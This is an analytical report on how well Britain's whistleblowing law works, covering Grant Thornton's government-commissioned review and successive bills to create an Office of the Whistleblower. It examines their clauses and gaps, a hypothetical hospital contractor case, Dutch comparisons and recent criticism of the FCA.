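Employers and regulators accept reports from many people the law does not protect. Employers told Grant Thornton that they listen to volunteers, students, suppliers, subcontractors and franchisees because they want to know about problems in their business. Prescribed persons take reports from customers and other members of the public for the same reason. A supplier who rings a company's whistleblowing hotline and then loses the contract would probably have no claim.

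Many employers also invite staff to raise any concern, including breaches of company policy that may fall outside the legal list of wrongdoing. One whistleblower in financial services said their employer had told them their concerns qualified for protection, but a tribunal decided they did not. Grant Thornton calls this an "expectation gap". This is one person's account, but the gap is easy to confirm by comparing an employer's policy with the Act.

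Many whistleblowers, employers and regulators found the public interest test vague. One employer's representative said that misconduct by a senior manager might meet the test when the same behaviour by a junior employee would not, because the manager has more influence. Another thought that public sector workers could meet it more easily. According to some of the literature, people who cannot predict what a judge will decide may keep quiet. This is plausible, but without case law or usable data from judgments, the research cannot show how often claims fail because of the test.

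### Where people report and what happens next

The study's best figures come from prescribed persons' annual reports, which record 193,260 disclosures over five years. The annual total rose from 38,351 in 2019–20 to 52,065 in 2020–21, then fell to 48,972. Three sectors account for 96% of the disclosures, and one body dominates each: HM Revenue and Customs, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator.

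Grant Thornton concludes that disclosures are rising. That may be right, but regulators count them in different ways, and some include reports that could never qualify for protection. Grant Thornton assumed that these inconsistencies stayed the same throughout the period. Yet disclosures in the three largest sectors doubled between 2017–18 and 2018–19, and when the Pensions Regulator changed its policy in 2022–23, its figure fell by 99.9%. An increase could reflect more wrongdoing, more trust in regulators or a broader definition of a disclosure.

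Most of the whistleblowers who went to a prescribed person said they had known which one to approach from their careers, their own research or a whistleblowing organisation. Regulators and lawyers described more confusion, and one regulator said that as many as 90% of the disclosures it receives are outside its remit. The regulators' and lawyers' account is probably a better guide to the general experience, since the whistleblowers in the study were unusually well connected to sources of advice. Claimants can also use the tribunal claim form to ask the tribunal to notify the relevant regulator, but one stakeholder's report suggests that the information is rarely passed on.

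Employers described sorting reports before deciding what to do with them. One said that about 10% to 15% led to a formal investigation, and another said that the vast majority of the concerns it receives are personal grievances or other human resources matters. Some employers had taken steps to protect whistleblowers. One keeps the staff who talk to them separate from those who investigate, and another asks them about victimisation for up to six months after an investigation ends.

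Two stakeholder reports in the literature review suggest that, in workplaces in general, a quarter of workers know of some wrongdoing, more than half of those workers stay silent, and employers investigate only about a quarter of the concerns they receive.

Whistleblowers themselves gave even bleaker accounts, and most said their employer had retaliated. Some described cover-ups or sham investigations, and one alleged that their employer had rewritten an investigation's terms of reference to get the answer it wanted. Another said their employer had dismissed concerns that an external investigator later substantiated. Grant Thornton accepted participants' accounts as accurate and did not investigate the underlying disputes, so these remain allegations.

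Prescribed persons generally treat a disclosure as intelligence about an organisation. They might inspect the organisation, use the disclosure in assessing risk or pass it to another authority, but they often do not investigate it separately. Some regulators said they have no power to investigate individual concerns. One generally has no further contact with the whistleblower after receiving the report, while others keep in regular touch. According to the literature and participants, only financial regulators have a clear mandate to investigate retaliation against whistleblowers.

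Regulators can also expose the people who report to them. One acknowledged that when it asks an organisation for assurances about a concern, the organisation sometimes works out who raised it. This admission is more persuasive than most of the testimony in the study because a regulator has little reason to invent something so unflattering.

### Redress, awareness and culture

Opinion on tribunals was mostly hostile because of their cost, delay and stress, and other evidence supports these complaints. But one whistleblower said they were happy with the process so far, and another liked that claimants do not usually risk paying the other side's costs. A further criticism, made in several sources in the literature, is that tribunals leave the wrongdoing itself uncorrected.

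Most of the whistleblowers did not know their rights when they first spoke up. Some did not think of themselves as whistleblowers until their employer retaliated. One had raised concerns only in conversation and later struggled to prove it to a tribunal. Few of the employers regularly consulted the government's guidance, and one, in a sector without its own regulator, had never heard of prescribed persons before the research. The participants were discussing guidance from 2015 and 2017, which the government has since updated.

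Regulators disagreed about the annual reports they have to publish. Some thought the reports built trust and made their work more visible. One participant called the duty to publish them "a completely pointless exercise", and another complained that the reports encourage freedom of information requests from people trying to identify whistleblowers.

Some of the literature suggests that the stigma of whistleblowing has faded a little. Grant Thornton could not tell whether PIDA caused the spread of whistleblowing procedures, because firms also have their own reasons to adopt them. The benefits employers mentioned included a 5% to 10% cut in thefts. Most of the whistleblowers felt that speaking up had not been worth it. One would do it again, but very differently, and another would go to the press first.

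Some participants also described abuse of the system. One employer said that someone at risk of losing their job had raised a concern for tactical reasons. Several people in a whistleblowers' focus group had also seen spurious or malicious claims and thought employers needed some protection from them, but nobody could say how common such claims are.

### Suggestions without recommendations

Grant Thornton lists roughly 60 suggestions in an appendix, grouped by theme. The table gives a selection.

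| Theme | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Protect people outside the definition of worker; clarify or remove the public interest test; take whistleblowing out of employment law |
| Disclosure routes | Oblige organisations to have procedures for receiving and responding to concerns; create a central prescribed body; add regulators for sectors without one |
| Response to concerns | Set national standards with consequences for breaches; require prescribed persons to investigate; create a separate investigative body |
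| Protection | Make it an offence to harm a whistleblower; create an independent body that can investigate retaliation and fine employers |
| Redress | Reverse the burden of proof; train specialist judges; ban non-disclosure agreements in settlements; establish an oversight body or adjudicator |
| Awareness | Give workers clearer guidance; have regulators communicate with one another more often |
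| Culture | Create a central body for whistleblowing; improve mental health support; consider rewards on the American model |

Grant Thornton did not count or rank supporters, so it is not possible to say how much support each idea had. It also did not assess whether any suggestion was affordable, feasible or desirable. Some suggestions conflict. Some would extend protection to more people, while others would limit such extensions, and the list includes both adding prescribed persons and removing those that overlap.

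Proposals for a central body differ on whether it would receive reports, investigate wrongdoing, punish retaliation or decide disputes. Someone who wants a single place to send reports may not want it to have the power to fine employers. The interviews provide only limited evidence of opinion on a central body. One employer thought it would suit its industry better because its staff had no obvious outside body to go to, but some other employers preferred sector-specific regulators.

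Grant Thornton states that the suggestions it lists are not its own views, the department's views or formal recommendations, and that it reached no overall conclusion on whether the law is effective. However, Hill Dickinson's *Government-backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework and suggests changes* (2025) says that the study recommends an overhaul of the legislation. The National Law Review also treats the list as the reviewers' recommendations, and suggests that a bill to create an Office of the Whistleblower took up one of them. The influence probably ran mostly from bills to the report, because Grant Thornton drew on bills that had already been proposed.

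### Late publication and a mixed reception

The government had expected the research to finish by the end of 2023, and it finished soon after. In a letter to two peers on 18 March 2024, Offord (2024), a business minister in the Lords, said that the research was complete and that the aim was to publish "as soon as practicable". Grant Thornton's *Review of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* (2025) came out almost 16 months later, on 14 July 2025. A general election had brought Labour to power in the meantime, and the review carried a note that the previous government had commissioned it. By then its data on tribunal outcomes were more than four years old.

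Protect, which had contributed to the research, found the study useful for showing where the problems were but noted that it lacked concrete recommendations. Justin Madders, then the employment rights minister, had said it would be "a starting point for further work". Protect saw support in it for changes it already wanted, including protection for more people, a duty on employers to investigate, and a dismissal test under which the disclosure need only be one of the reasons for the dismissal. The study describes the problems these changes address but does not test whether the changes would work. In a joint letter drafted that September, Protect and other campaigners asked for a cross-government strategy, led by a "Whistleblowing Champion", to replace what they called fragmented oversight.

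The journalist David Hencke wrote in *Government commissioned research reveals whistleblowers have no faith in the system* that the study painted a "devastating picture". That is true of the experiences of the whistleblowers who took part. The researchers, Harris, Morris and colleagues, give a more restrained account in *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. They describe uneven results on all three of PIDA's aims, with strong practice in some places and gaps in others, and advise employers to treat the findings as early warnings rather than verdicts. Their account fits the evidence better, given how hard it was to find people for whom the system had worked.

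### A separate check on the civil service

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, separately investigated whistleblowing in the civil service in 2023. It concluded that the government needed to do more to make staff aware of how to report concerns, assure them that reporting was safe, and learn from the concerns they raised. The NAO can demand departments' records, so it did not have to rely on volunteers as Grant Thornton did. Both studies found problems with awareness and fear, and their different methods make those findings more credible, at least for government departments.

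MPs followed this up on 17 April 2024, when the Public Accounts Committee's *Investigation into whistleblowing in the civil service* (2024) took evidence from senior personnel officials at the Cabinet Office and HM Revenue and Customs. The civil service is a large employer with central policies and outside auditors. Private companies seldom face an equivalent check. For information about them, Grant Thornton had to rely mainly on what a few willing employers and the whistleblowers it could find chose to tell it.

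## What the bills for an Office of the Whistleblower would create

The APPG for Whistleblowing recommended an independent Office of the Whistleblower in July 2019, and members of both Houses have been trying to create one since. Browne Jacobson's *Bill to establish an “Office of the Whistleblower”* (2022) mentions unsuccessful attempts in 2020 and 2021, and at least six more have followed. None of the bills got beyond second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles. The proposals differ over whom the Office would protect, what it could order and whether PIDA would stay in force.

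### The versions since 2021

| Date | Proposal | Sponsor | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2021 | Office of the Whistleblower Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer, Liberal Democrat | Second reading on 25 June 2021; fell with the session |
| 26 April 2022 | Whistleblowing Bill (Commons) | Mary Robinson, Conservative | Fell before second reading |
| 13 June 2022 | Protection for Whistleblowing Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer | Second reading on 2 December 2022; fell with the session |
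| 9 May 2023 | Amendment to the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer | No Office resulted |
| 24 January 2024 | Whistleblowing Bill (Commons) | Mary Robinson | Fell before second reading |
| 18 December 2024 | Office of the Whistleblower Bill (Commons) | Gareth Snell, Labour | Fell before second reading, when the session ended in 2026 |
| 16 July 2025 | Amendment 95 to the Employment Rights Bill (Lords) | Baroness Kramer | Kramer did not move it |

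Kramer, a former co-chair of the APPG, began with UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill [HL]*, a 2021 text with only four clauses. The Office would have directed and monitored "relevant bodies", which ministers would name later in regulations. It would also have kept a panel of accredited law firms and advisers, run a fund to support whistleblowers, and paid redress to people whose disclosures had harmed their employment, reputation or career. The Office could have consulted on replacing PIDA, but the bill left PIDA in force and covered only people who made protected disclosures under the existing legislation.

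In the debates reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 contributions to the Office of the Whistleblower Bill [HL] 2021-22* (2021), Lord Callanan, then a business minister, objected that making the Office responsible for compensation might break the link between retaliation and the employer's liability. In the same debate, a peer reported that Protect wanted specific legal obligations on employers and regulators. Kramer's 2022 bill would partly address both points by making the party responsible for the retaliation pay the redress and by giving employers and regulators duties of their own. It dropped the support fund and the panel of advisers, leaving the Office with a general function of supporting whistleblowers.

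Robinson's first bill reached the Commons on 26 April 2022, according to WhistleblowersUK. Parallel Parliament lists eleven supporters, including Kevin Hollinrake, who launched the government's review of whistleblowing law as business minister eleven months later. The bill was due a second reading on 6 May, but the parliamentary session ended before then.

In 2023 Kramer proposed a narrower amendment, which would have set up an Office for Whistleblowers to receive reports about economic crime only. Church in Parliament's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill* (2023) reports that the Bishop of St Albans spoke in support of it.

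Robinson returned to the larger scheme in a second bill in January 2024. According to its long title, or formal statement of purpose, in UK Parliament's *Whistleblowing Bill*, the Office would set, monitor and enforce standards, provide disclosure and advice services, direct investigations and order redress. The bill would also create criminal offences and repeal PIDA. Betts (2024) told Robinson in a letter, *Private Member’s Bill*, that the members of the Commons Levelling Up, Housing and Communities Committee who had discussed the bill supported it.

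The long title of Snell's December 2024 bill, reproduced in UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill*, is very similar but omits the criminal offences and the repeal of PIDA. Parliament's page for the bill has no clauses, so the long title is the only official evidence of the Office's powers in this version. Introducing the bill, Snell said the Office would also collect data on disclosures from public bodies and other organisations, so that someone would notice if staff reported the same problem to different managers (Parallel Parliament, *Office of the Whistleblower*, 2024).

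WhistleblowersUK says in *The Office of the Whistleblower* (2026), a set of questions and answers, that its own legal panel drafted the bill Snell introduced, that Kramer and Robinson had introduced it before him, and that it includes criminal offences for retaliation. Those offences are in the group's draft and in Robinson's long title, but Snell's long title does not mention them. Its closing words, "and for connected purposes", might have allowed them, but nobody can be sure because Snell's bill has no clauses to check.

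Kramer's amendment of July 2025, which Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* gives in full, would have added the Office to the Employment Rights Act 1996 and kept the surrounding law. It would have protected only workers, and only for disclosures related to their employment. Any whistleblower who lost their job could have taken the case to the Office, even if nobody had cited whistleblowing as a cause. Intentional or reckless retaliation would have become an offence, and organisations could have been fined up to 10% of their global turnover. Employment tribunals would have heard these cases, although they do not try crimes.

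Kramer did not move the amendment because the government had published Grant Thornton's research two days earlier, which she thought left ministers no choice but to begin fundamental reform. She instead asked the House to vote on a separate amendment, which included a duty on certain employers to investigate disclosures.

### Who counts as a whistleblower in the 2022 bill

Kramer's most detailed design is in UK Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill [HL]*, which has 28 clauses and would apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

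Clause 2 defines a whistleblower as any person who has made a protected disclosure, is making one or intends to. It also covers someone whom an employer or other "relevant person" perceives as doing so, such as an employee sacked because a manager wrongly suspected them of tipping off a regulator. The person need not be a worker, so volunteers, non-executive directors, suppliers, patients and relatives would qualify.

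The list of wrongdoing in clause 1 is longer than PIDA's, adding regulatory breaches, mismanagement of public funds and misuse or abuse of authority. Ministers could add other matters by regulations. The list omits sexual harassment because the bill predates its addition to PIDA's list, though most reports of it would probably fit under another heading, such as a criminal offence or a danger to health.

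Whistleblowers could go to the Office, a relevant person, someone they reasonably believe is a relevant person, or anyone else to whom disclosure is reasonable. This would replace PIDA's graduated conditions with something close to a single test of reasonableness. A journalist could be a proper recipient without the whistleblower having to show that one of PIDA's four situations exists.

Clause 1 is less clear than PIDA about mistaken disclosures. Under PIDA, a worker's reasonable belief is enough, but the bill requires the disclosure to be "made in the public interest" and relate to a listed matter, and does not mention belief. "Relates to" is looser than PIDA's "tends to show", so many mistaken reports would still qualify. But it is unclear whether a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds for thinking the disclosure is in the public interest. Clause 23, which gives whistleblowers a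 defence to some criminal charges, does refer to reasonable belief, so the omission from clause 1 may be an oversight.

Relevant persons, under clause 3, are employers, bodies acting for groups of employers, regulators, public authorities, organisations with a statutory duty to safeguard people, and anyone else whom ministers prescribe. They would have three main duties:

- not to subject anyone to detriment for whistleblowing, or cause or permit others to do so
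- to respond promptly and cooperatively to the Office's requests
- to deal with protected disclosures according to the Office's standards

Detriment means anything that causes "disadvantage, loss or harm". The ban on detriment would also protect people associated with a whistleblower, those who help someone make a disclosure, and those who give evidence.

### Standards and investigations

Clause 6 is the bill's main remedy for the lack of any duty on employers to act on warnings. The Office would set minimum standards for handling disclosures, which would have to cover confidentiality, screening and investigation methods, referrals to other bodies, and what to tell the whistleblower and the Office. It could also accredit an organisation's whistleblowing scheme as meeting the standards. Regulators are also "relevant persons" under the bill, so the standards would bind the Care Quality Commission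 as well as the hospitals it inspects.

Clause 24 would require the Office to consult Acas, the British Standards Institution and ministers, including Welsh and Scottish ministers on devolved matters, before it could enforce these standards. Each House of Parliament would then have to approve them, as would the devolved legislatures in their own fields. Until then, employers would have no specific rules to follow.

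Clause 7 deals with disclosures made to the Office itself. Ministers would set most of its powers by regulations, including powers to enter and inspect premises. The regulations would have to let the Office assess each disclosure, filter out any that were frivolous, malicious or vexatious, and refer the rest to the relevant regulator. They would also have to let it investigate for itself if any of four conditions applied:

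- the whistleblower has no access to an accredited scheme
- the whistleblower reasonably believes they are suffering retaliation or obstruction in using one
- using the scheme would risk the concealment or destruction of evidence
- the Office thinks there is a serious or imminent risk to the public

The Office could separately look into a report that an organisation had failed to meet the standards. Whistleblowers would have to complain within six months of the act or failure they were complaining about, or of the last one in a series. The Office could accept a later complaint if it had not been reasonably practicable to complain in time.

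In December 2022, Kramer told the Lords that the office would be compact, working through regulators and investigating cases itself only where no regulator was available (Parallel Parliament, 2022). Clause 7 is considerably wider. A whistleblower who reasonably believed that their employer was punishing them for using its scheme would meet the second condition, however many regulators covered the industry.

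### Notices and orders

The Office could obtain evidence by sending anyone an information notice stating what it wanted, why, and by when. The recipient could withhold communications covered by legal professional privilege and, generally, anything that would expose them to prosecution for an offence outside the bill. Destroying or falsifying the material to keep it from the Office would be a crime.

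Recipients of these notices would not have to comply until the time for appealing had expired, which clause 17 would set at no less than 12 weeks. An appeal would delay the deadline further. If the Office stated why it needed the information urgently, the recipient might have as little as 24 hours to comply. If the recipient still refused, the Office could ask the First-tier Tribunal, an existing tribunal that hears appeals against many official decisions, to order disclosure.

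The Office would enforce the standards through action notices. If an organisation was breaching the standards, or had breached them and seemed likely to continue or repeat the breach, the Office could order it to take specified steps or to stop doing something. The same timetable would apply, with the same exception for urgent cases. An action notice could make a company investigate a warning it had ignored, but probably could not make it repair a dangerous machine, because the Office's standards concern how organisations handle disclosures. The safety regulator would still decide whether to order repairs.

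Two kinds of order would deal with retaliation. One is an interim relief order, which the Office could make whenever it considered one reasonably necessary to protect a whistleblower's interests during an investigation. This test is much easier to satisfy than the "pretty good chance" test that employment tribunals apply now. The order would also be available to people who still had their jobs. The bill does not list the forms of relief or specify whether the recipient would have to repay money if the complaint failed.

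The Office would make a redress order if it concluded that a relevant person had caused detriment. The order would have to include uncapped compensation for any loss and could require other steps, perhaps reinstatement or a corrected reference. The Office would assume that the detriment happened because of the whistleblowing unless the relevant person proved otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Under current law, by contrast, newer employees have to prove the reason for a dismissal. The Office could also order redress for detriment caused by negligence.

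### Appeals, penalties and crimes

Anyone who received a notice, order or penalty could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. Whistleblowers could also appeal, including against a refusal to order redress or a finding that a complaint was frivolous. In most appeals the tribunal would consider the matter afresh, with new evidence if necessary, and could substitute its own decision. In appeals against information notices, it would consider only whether the material was relevant to the Office's functions. A further appeal on a point of law would go to the Upper Tribunal.

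An employer with money and patience could therefore still litigate but, as Kramer pointed out, it would face the Office instead of a lone whistleblower. A whistleblower whom the Office had turned down would have to bring their own appeal, and the bill has no provision for paying their lawyer. The bill specifies whether an employer must comply with information and action notices while its appeal is pending, but does not do so for redress orders.

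Anyone who failed to take all reasonable steps to comply with a notice or order would risk a civil penalty. Individuals could be fined up to 10% of gross annual income, capped at £50,000, and organisations up to 10% of annual global turnover, capped at £18 million. Baroness Altmann, a Conservative peer who supported the bill, questioned the £18 million cap because a very large multinational might treat it as a cost of doing business. Kramer's 2025 amendment kept the 10% limit on fines for organisations but had no cap in pounds.

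Intentional or reckless retaliation would be a crime, with up to 18 months in prison for the most serious cases. The Office would bring the prosecutions, but the drafting needs correcting. Clause 4 refers to offences "specified in Part 3", which deals with tribunal appeals, while the offences are actually in Part 5.

Clauses 22 and 23 would protect the disclosure itself. A confidentiality agreement between a worker and an employer already cannot prevent a protected disclosure. The bill would extend this rule to agreements between other parties and let the Office declare an agreement invalid. Nobody could sue a whistleblower for making a protected disclosure. Whistleblowers prosecuted for revealing information unlawfully would have a defence if they had made a protected disclosure or reasonably believed that they had. At present, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is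 a crime. The defence has no exception for official secrets, so it would be one of the bill's largest changes.

### Repealing PIDA

Clause 26 would repeal PIDA and cancel the amendments it made to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The *Whistleblowing Bill* drafted by the campaign group WhistleblowersUK is very close to the Lords text but lists the sections for repeal by number. The list includes the sections that define a protected disclosure, prohibit detriment, make a whistleblowing dismissal automatically unfair, and provide for prescribed persons and their annual reports.

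A nurse sacked for reporting unsafe staffing would then complain to the Office. She might still be able to claim ordinary unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal if she had worked at the hospital for long enough. If the hospital had cut her shifts instead of sacking her, she could not bring a whistleblowing claim to the tribunal.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 questions and answers, in which WhistleblowersUK says twice that the employment tribunal will remain an alternative. Its own draft would remove the rights that the tribunal now enforces in whistleblowing cases. The long title of Snell's bill does not mention the repeal, so that version may have been meant to keep both routes, but the clauses WhistleblowersUK publishes would not keep both.

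Whistleblowing organisations disagree about repealing PIDA. GPA's *[UK] Details of new Protection for Whistleblowing Bill*, which reposts a House of Lords Library summary, reports that several welcomed the Office while some wanted PIDA reformed and kept. Altmann mentioned concerns about abolishing PIDA before the Office was well established. The bill would let the Secretary of State bring its clauses into force on different days, and so delay the repeal until the Office was working, but it would not require this.

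### A hospital contractor's case

Suppose an engineer owns a small company that services ventilators for several hospitals. At one NHS hospital, she finds that someone has falsified the safety records by logging tests that never took place. She tells the hospital's estates director, and two months later the hospital ends her company's contract.

Under present law, she is probably not a worker, because she is in business on her own account and the hospital is her customer. PIDA therefore probably does not protect her, however serious the falsification is. An agency engineer who found the same records could have a claim.

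| Stage | The 2022 bill | Present law |
|---|---|---|
| She reports the records to the hospital | She makes a protected disclosure, and the hospital must follow the Office's standards | She probably has no protection, and PIDA does not require the hospital to act |
| The hospital ignores her | The Office can investigate its handling of the report and issue an action notice | She can try a regulator, which PIDA does not oblige to investigate |
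| She fears that staff will delete the original logs | An urgent information notice can require the hospital to produce them, with a deadline of 24 hours or more | A regulator may be able to secure them with its own powers |
| The hospital ends the contract | She complains to the Office within six months, and the hospital must prove that it had another reason | She has no whistleblowing claim, though her company can sue if the hospital broke the contract |
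| She waits for a decision | The Office can make an interim relief order | She cannot apply for interim relief, which only dismissed employees can seek |
| She seeks compensation | The Office can order uncapped redress, and the hospital can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal | She can recover only what contract law allows |
| Patients still depend on untested ventilators | The Office refers the matter to a regulator, and its standards apply to how the regulator handles it | The regulator decides what to do under its own legislation |

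The complaint should not fail just because her company, rather than she personally, lost the contract. The bill bans detriment to people associated with a whistleblower, and "person" in British statutes normally includes a company.

The hospital's best defence would be an ordinary commercial reason. A cheaper bid from a rival, dated before her report, might well rebut the assumption of retaliation, but the defence would be weaker if the hospital had started looking for rivals the week after she spoke up. The Office would then have to value the lost contract. The bill contains no formula for this, so the Office would need to decide how long the contract would otherwise have lasted and whether to count work lost at other hospitals that heard about the dispute.

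Interim relief would be difficult too. The Office might order the hospital to keep paying the company, but it is not clear what it could do if another contractor had already started work. If the hospital had a turnover of £600 million and defied an order, the fine would be capped at £18 million, because 10% of turnover would be £60 million. The fine would come out of an NHS budget. A manager who had ended the contract in revenge could also face prosecution.

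The engineer would fare differently under other versions. Kramer's 2021 bill relied on PIDA's definitions, and the 2025 amendment covered only workers, so neither would have protected her. Snell described the Office as being for anybody who sees wrongdoing, which suggests it would cover the engineer, but the long title does not define a whistleblower.

### What the texts leave open

None of the published texts gives the Office a budget. Kramer said in 2022 that fines on those who retaliate would pay for it. Clause 19 lets the Office keep its civil penalties, but it could impose them only on people who disobeyed its notices or orders. A hospital that retaliated and then promptly paid what the Office ordered would owe no penalty. Courts could fine people convicted of retaliation, but nothing in the bill directs that money to the Office. The Office would therefore earn less as more employers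 complied, and it would need money before it had issued any notices.

WhistleblowersUK now adds that any surplus from fines would return to the Treasury, so that the Office would not profit from enforcement. Neither its draft nor the Lords bill contains such a provision. Clause 27 allows public money to cover the Secretary of State's expenditure under the Act, which could presumably include start-up costs, but it sets no amount.

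Staffing would depend on how many cases the Office took, and the bills give little guidance on that. If the Office investigated only 1% as many disclosures as regulators recorded in 2021–22, it would have about 490 cases a year, some of them as complicated as a long tribunal hearing. Clause 7 sets conditions for an investigation but does not specify which cases the Office must take, how serious they must be or how quickly it must finish. The only clear grounds for turning a whistleblower away are lateness and a finding that the complaint is frivolous, malicious or vexatious.

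WhistleblowersUK suggests a narrower threshold in its questions and answers. The Office would refer disclosures to an existing regulator and monitor what happened, and would investigate directly only where no suitable regulator existed or several had a claim to the matter. This Office would be smaller than the one in clause 7.

The bills' largest gap is in how they divide authority between the Office and regulators. Robinson's and Snell's long titles both refer to a power to "direct whistleblowing investigations", which could mean running them or telling a regulator how to run its own. The 2021 bill clearly included a power to give directions to relevant bodies. The 2022 bill would let the Office enforce its handling standards against a regulator, but it has no rule for what happens if the two disagree about the underlying facts or want to investigate the same employer at the same time. Snell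 counted 88 bodies that can receive whistleblowers' disclosures, so there are many regulators to coordinate.

The Office's independence is also uncertain. The long titles of Robinson's and Snell's bills describe it as independent. Under the 2022 text, the Secretary of State would appoint its head, the "Whistleblowing Officer", and the board overseeing the Officer's work, and could make further rules about the Office's functions and governance. The Office would report to Parliament and the devolved legislatures. Ministers appoint the heads of many public bodies that act independently, but the Office would sometimes investigate government departments, and the bill has no rules on length of appointment or grounds for removal.

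### Why these bills rarely pass

The government controls most of the time in the Commons, and a private member's bill that runs out of time falls when the session ends. Snell introduced his bill under the ten minute rule, which allows an MP a short speech in favour of a new bill. Parallel Parliament notes that such bills have little chance of going further without unanimous consent or the government's support. Snell's bill was due a second reading on 25 April 2025, but it fell with no event recorded after its first reading, according to Parallel Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill 2024-26*.

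Robinson's 2024 bill was a presentation bill, which an MP introduces without a speech. Westminster Brief's *Whistleblowing Bill* describes such bills as usually a way to register a policy position. Peers can introduce bills more easily and are more likely to get a debate, as Kramer did twice, but a Lords bill must still pass the Commons.

Government support would have overcome these obstacles, but successive governments have not provided it. In 2021 Callanan rejected the Office mainly because he thought it would duplicate the work of regulators. Parallel Parliament's *Protection for Whistleblowing Bill [HL]* (2022) records that in 2022 he repeated that concern and added that it was premature to legislate before the planned review. Amendments to government bills offer a better chance, because ministers want those bills to pass and have to find time for them. Kramer tried such amendments in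 2023 and 2025. According to Snell, Labour supported the Office in opposition, including through amendments to the economic crime bill.

In office, Labour has been polite but noncommittal. Liberal Democrat MPs raised the proposal in a Commons debate on 23 February 2026 about the government's response on Lord Mandelson. The minister Darren Jones replied that he was happy to look at the details if they wrote to him (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). In late May, after Snell's bill had fallen, WhistleblowersUK still described it as the last version introduced, and no MP or peer appears to have presented a successor since.

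## Whether an Office would cure the failures

The clearest advantage of an Office of the Whistleblower is that it could stop retaliation while it is happening. Regulators also need an outside body to check how they treat whistleblowers, though an existing ombudsman could do that. Parliament could fix most of the other failures in the present law more cheaply. It could protect volunteers and contractors without creating a public body, and a legal duty on employers would probably get more warnings investigated than an Office could investigate itself. Experience elsewhere is also a reason for caution, because the closest existing equivalents mostly have weaker powers than the 2022 bill would grant, and the Dutch and Irish ones complete very few investigations.

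Iain Mitchell KC, who chairs WhistleblowersUK's legal panel, objects in the group's *Hillsborough Law makes an Office of the Whistleblower more important than ever* (2025) that British law treats retaliation as an employment matter, protects only workers and employees, and "rarely, if ever" leads anyone to investigate the reported wrongdoing. Other campaigners add that regulators respond unevenly and that nobody sets or enforces standards for handling reports. An Office might cure only some of these failures.

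### Stopping retaliation in time

A whistleblower who still has a job can do little under PIDA to stop an employer from isolating or demoting them. Under the 2022 bill, the Office could protect them with interim relief orders while it investigated.

A smaller reform would let tribunals grant interim relief in detriment claims and relax the "pretty good chance" test. This would help workers who have a lawyer and good documents. But they would still have to learn of the remedy in time, apply for it and argue against their own employer. An Office would take on much of that work, so it would probably protect more people.

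An Office would have to respond quickly, however, because an employer can easily dismiss someone within a few weeks. Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, gives a target of five days for contacting people who ask for advice. The wait had grown to six weeks by the end of the summer of 2025 and averaged three weeks at the end of the year.

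The Dutch figures also give little sign that the mere existence of an authority deters retaliation. In 88% of the whistleblower cases that the Dutch authority's advisers closed in 2025, the person had experienced some form of retaliation, and in a quarter the employer had dismissed them. People tend to seek advice because they are already in trouble, so the rate among all Dutch whistleblowers is presumably lower. The authority also cannot yet punish employers for retaliation, whereas the proposed Office could.

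### Getting someone to investigate

The Office could fill the gap that tribunals leave by investigating the warning itself or by ordering an employer to handle it properly.

A telephone call from an outside body is sometimes enough to make an employer act. A Dutch school employee reported that the chemistry classroom did not meet fire safety rules. The school did nothing until Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblowing authority, contacted it, and then it complied. The example is the authority's own and probably one of its better ones, but an intervention like this costs very little.

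A duty on employers to investigate would reach far more cases, because workers usually tell their employer first. It would also put the work on the organisation that has the documents and can fix the problem. But someone other than the whistleblower would need to be able to enforce the duty. If whistleblowers had to enforce it themselves by suing, it would have the same weakness as the rest of PIDA. Regulators could enforce it in their own industries, but some industries, such as retail and construction, have no specific prescribed person. An Office would be most useful there, as the enforcer of last resort.

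Ministers could also make tribunals refer every whistleblowing claim to a regulator, instead of only those where the claimant requests it on the claim form. Automatic referral would be cheap, but it would send regulators several thousand claims a year, and someone would have to sort them because many would be ordinary employment disputes.

### How regulators treat whistleblowers

Some regulators receive far more whistleblowing reports than others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received 1,375 new reports in the year to March 2026, according to figures collected by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. In 2024–25, the communications regulator Ofcom received 51 new qualifying disclosures, the energy regulator Ofgem 49 and the water regulator Ofwat 27. A regulator that receives one report a fortnight is unlikely to have many staff who specialise in handling them.

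The FCA has more experience with whistleblowers than most regulators, and a clearer mandate to look into retaliation, yet whistleblowers have complained about it for years. Some of the complaints came from its own staff. The FCA's *Senior independent director review into whistleblowing concerns* reports that in August 2024 a former employee publicly accused its chair, Ashley Alder, of failing to keep their identity confidential. A second former employee then made a similar allegation. Richard Lloyd, the board's senior independent director, reviewed both cases. According to Brown's *FCA pledges to 'further strengthen' whistleblowing policy*, Lloyd concluded that Alder had not followed the procedure "to the letter" but had tried to make sure that someone acted on the concerns.

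City AM's *FCA ‘strengthens’ internal whistleblowing policy after backlash* reports that a group of MPs later described the FCA's treatment of internal and external whistleblowers as "alarming". Whistleblowers told the MPs that the regulator had failed to investigate their reports and in some cases had actively harmed them. The FCA has since changed its internal policy. In a statement quoted in a freedom of information request (reproduced in FCA 2026), it called the allegations then under discussion "historic" and said it had improved how it managed cases.

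The criticism returned in 2026 after the death of Simon Andriesz, a whistleblower who had spent years asking the FCA for protection, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Whistleblower’s death leads to day of reckoning for UK regulator*. Complaints about the handling of whistleblowers dominated the regulator's annual public meeting on 6 October (Investment Week, *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism*, 2026). The same day, a group of MPs called for an independent investigation (Law360, *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked*). A week later, the Commons Treasury Committee pressed the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, about a planned review (Investment Week, *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship*, 2026).

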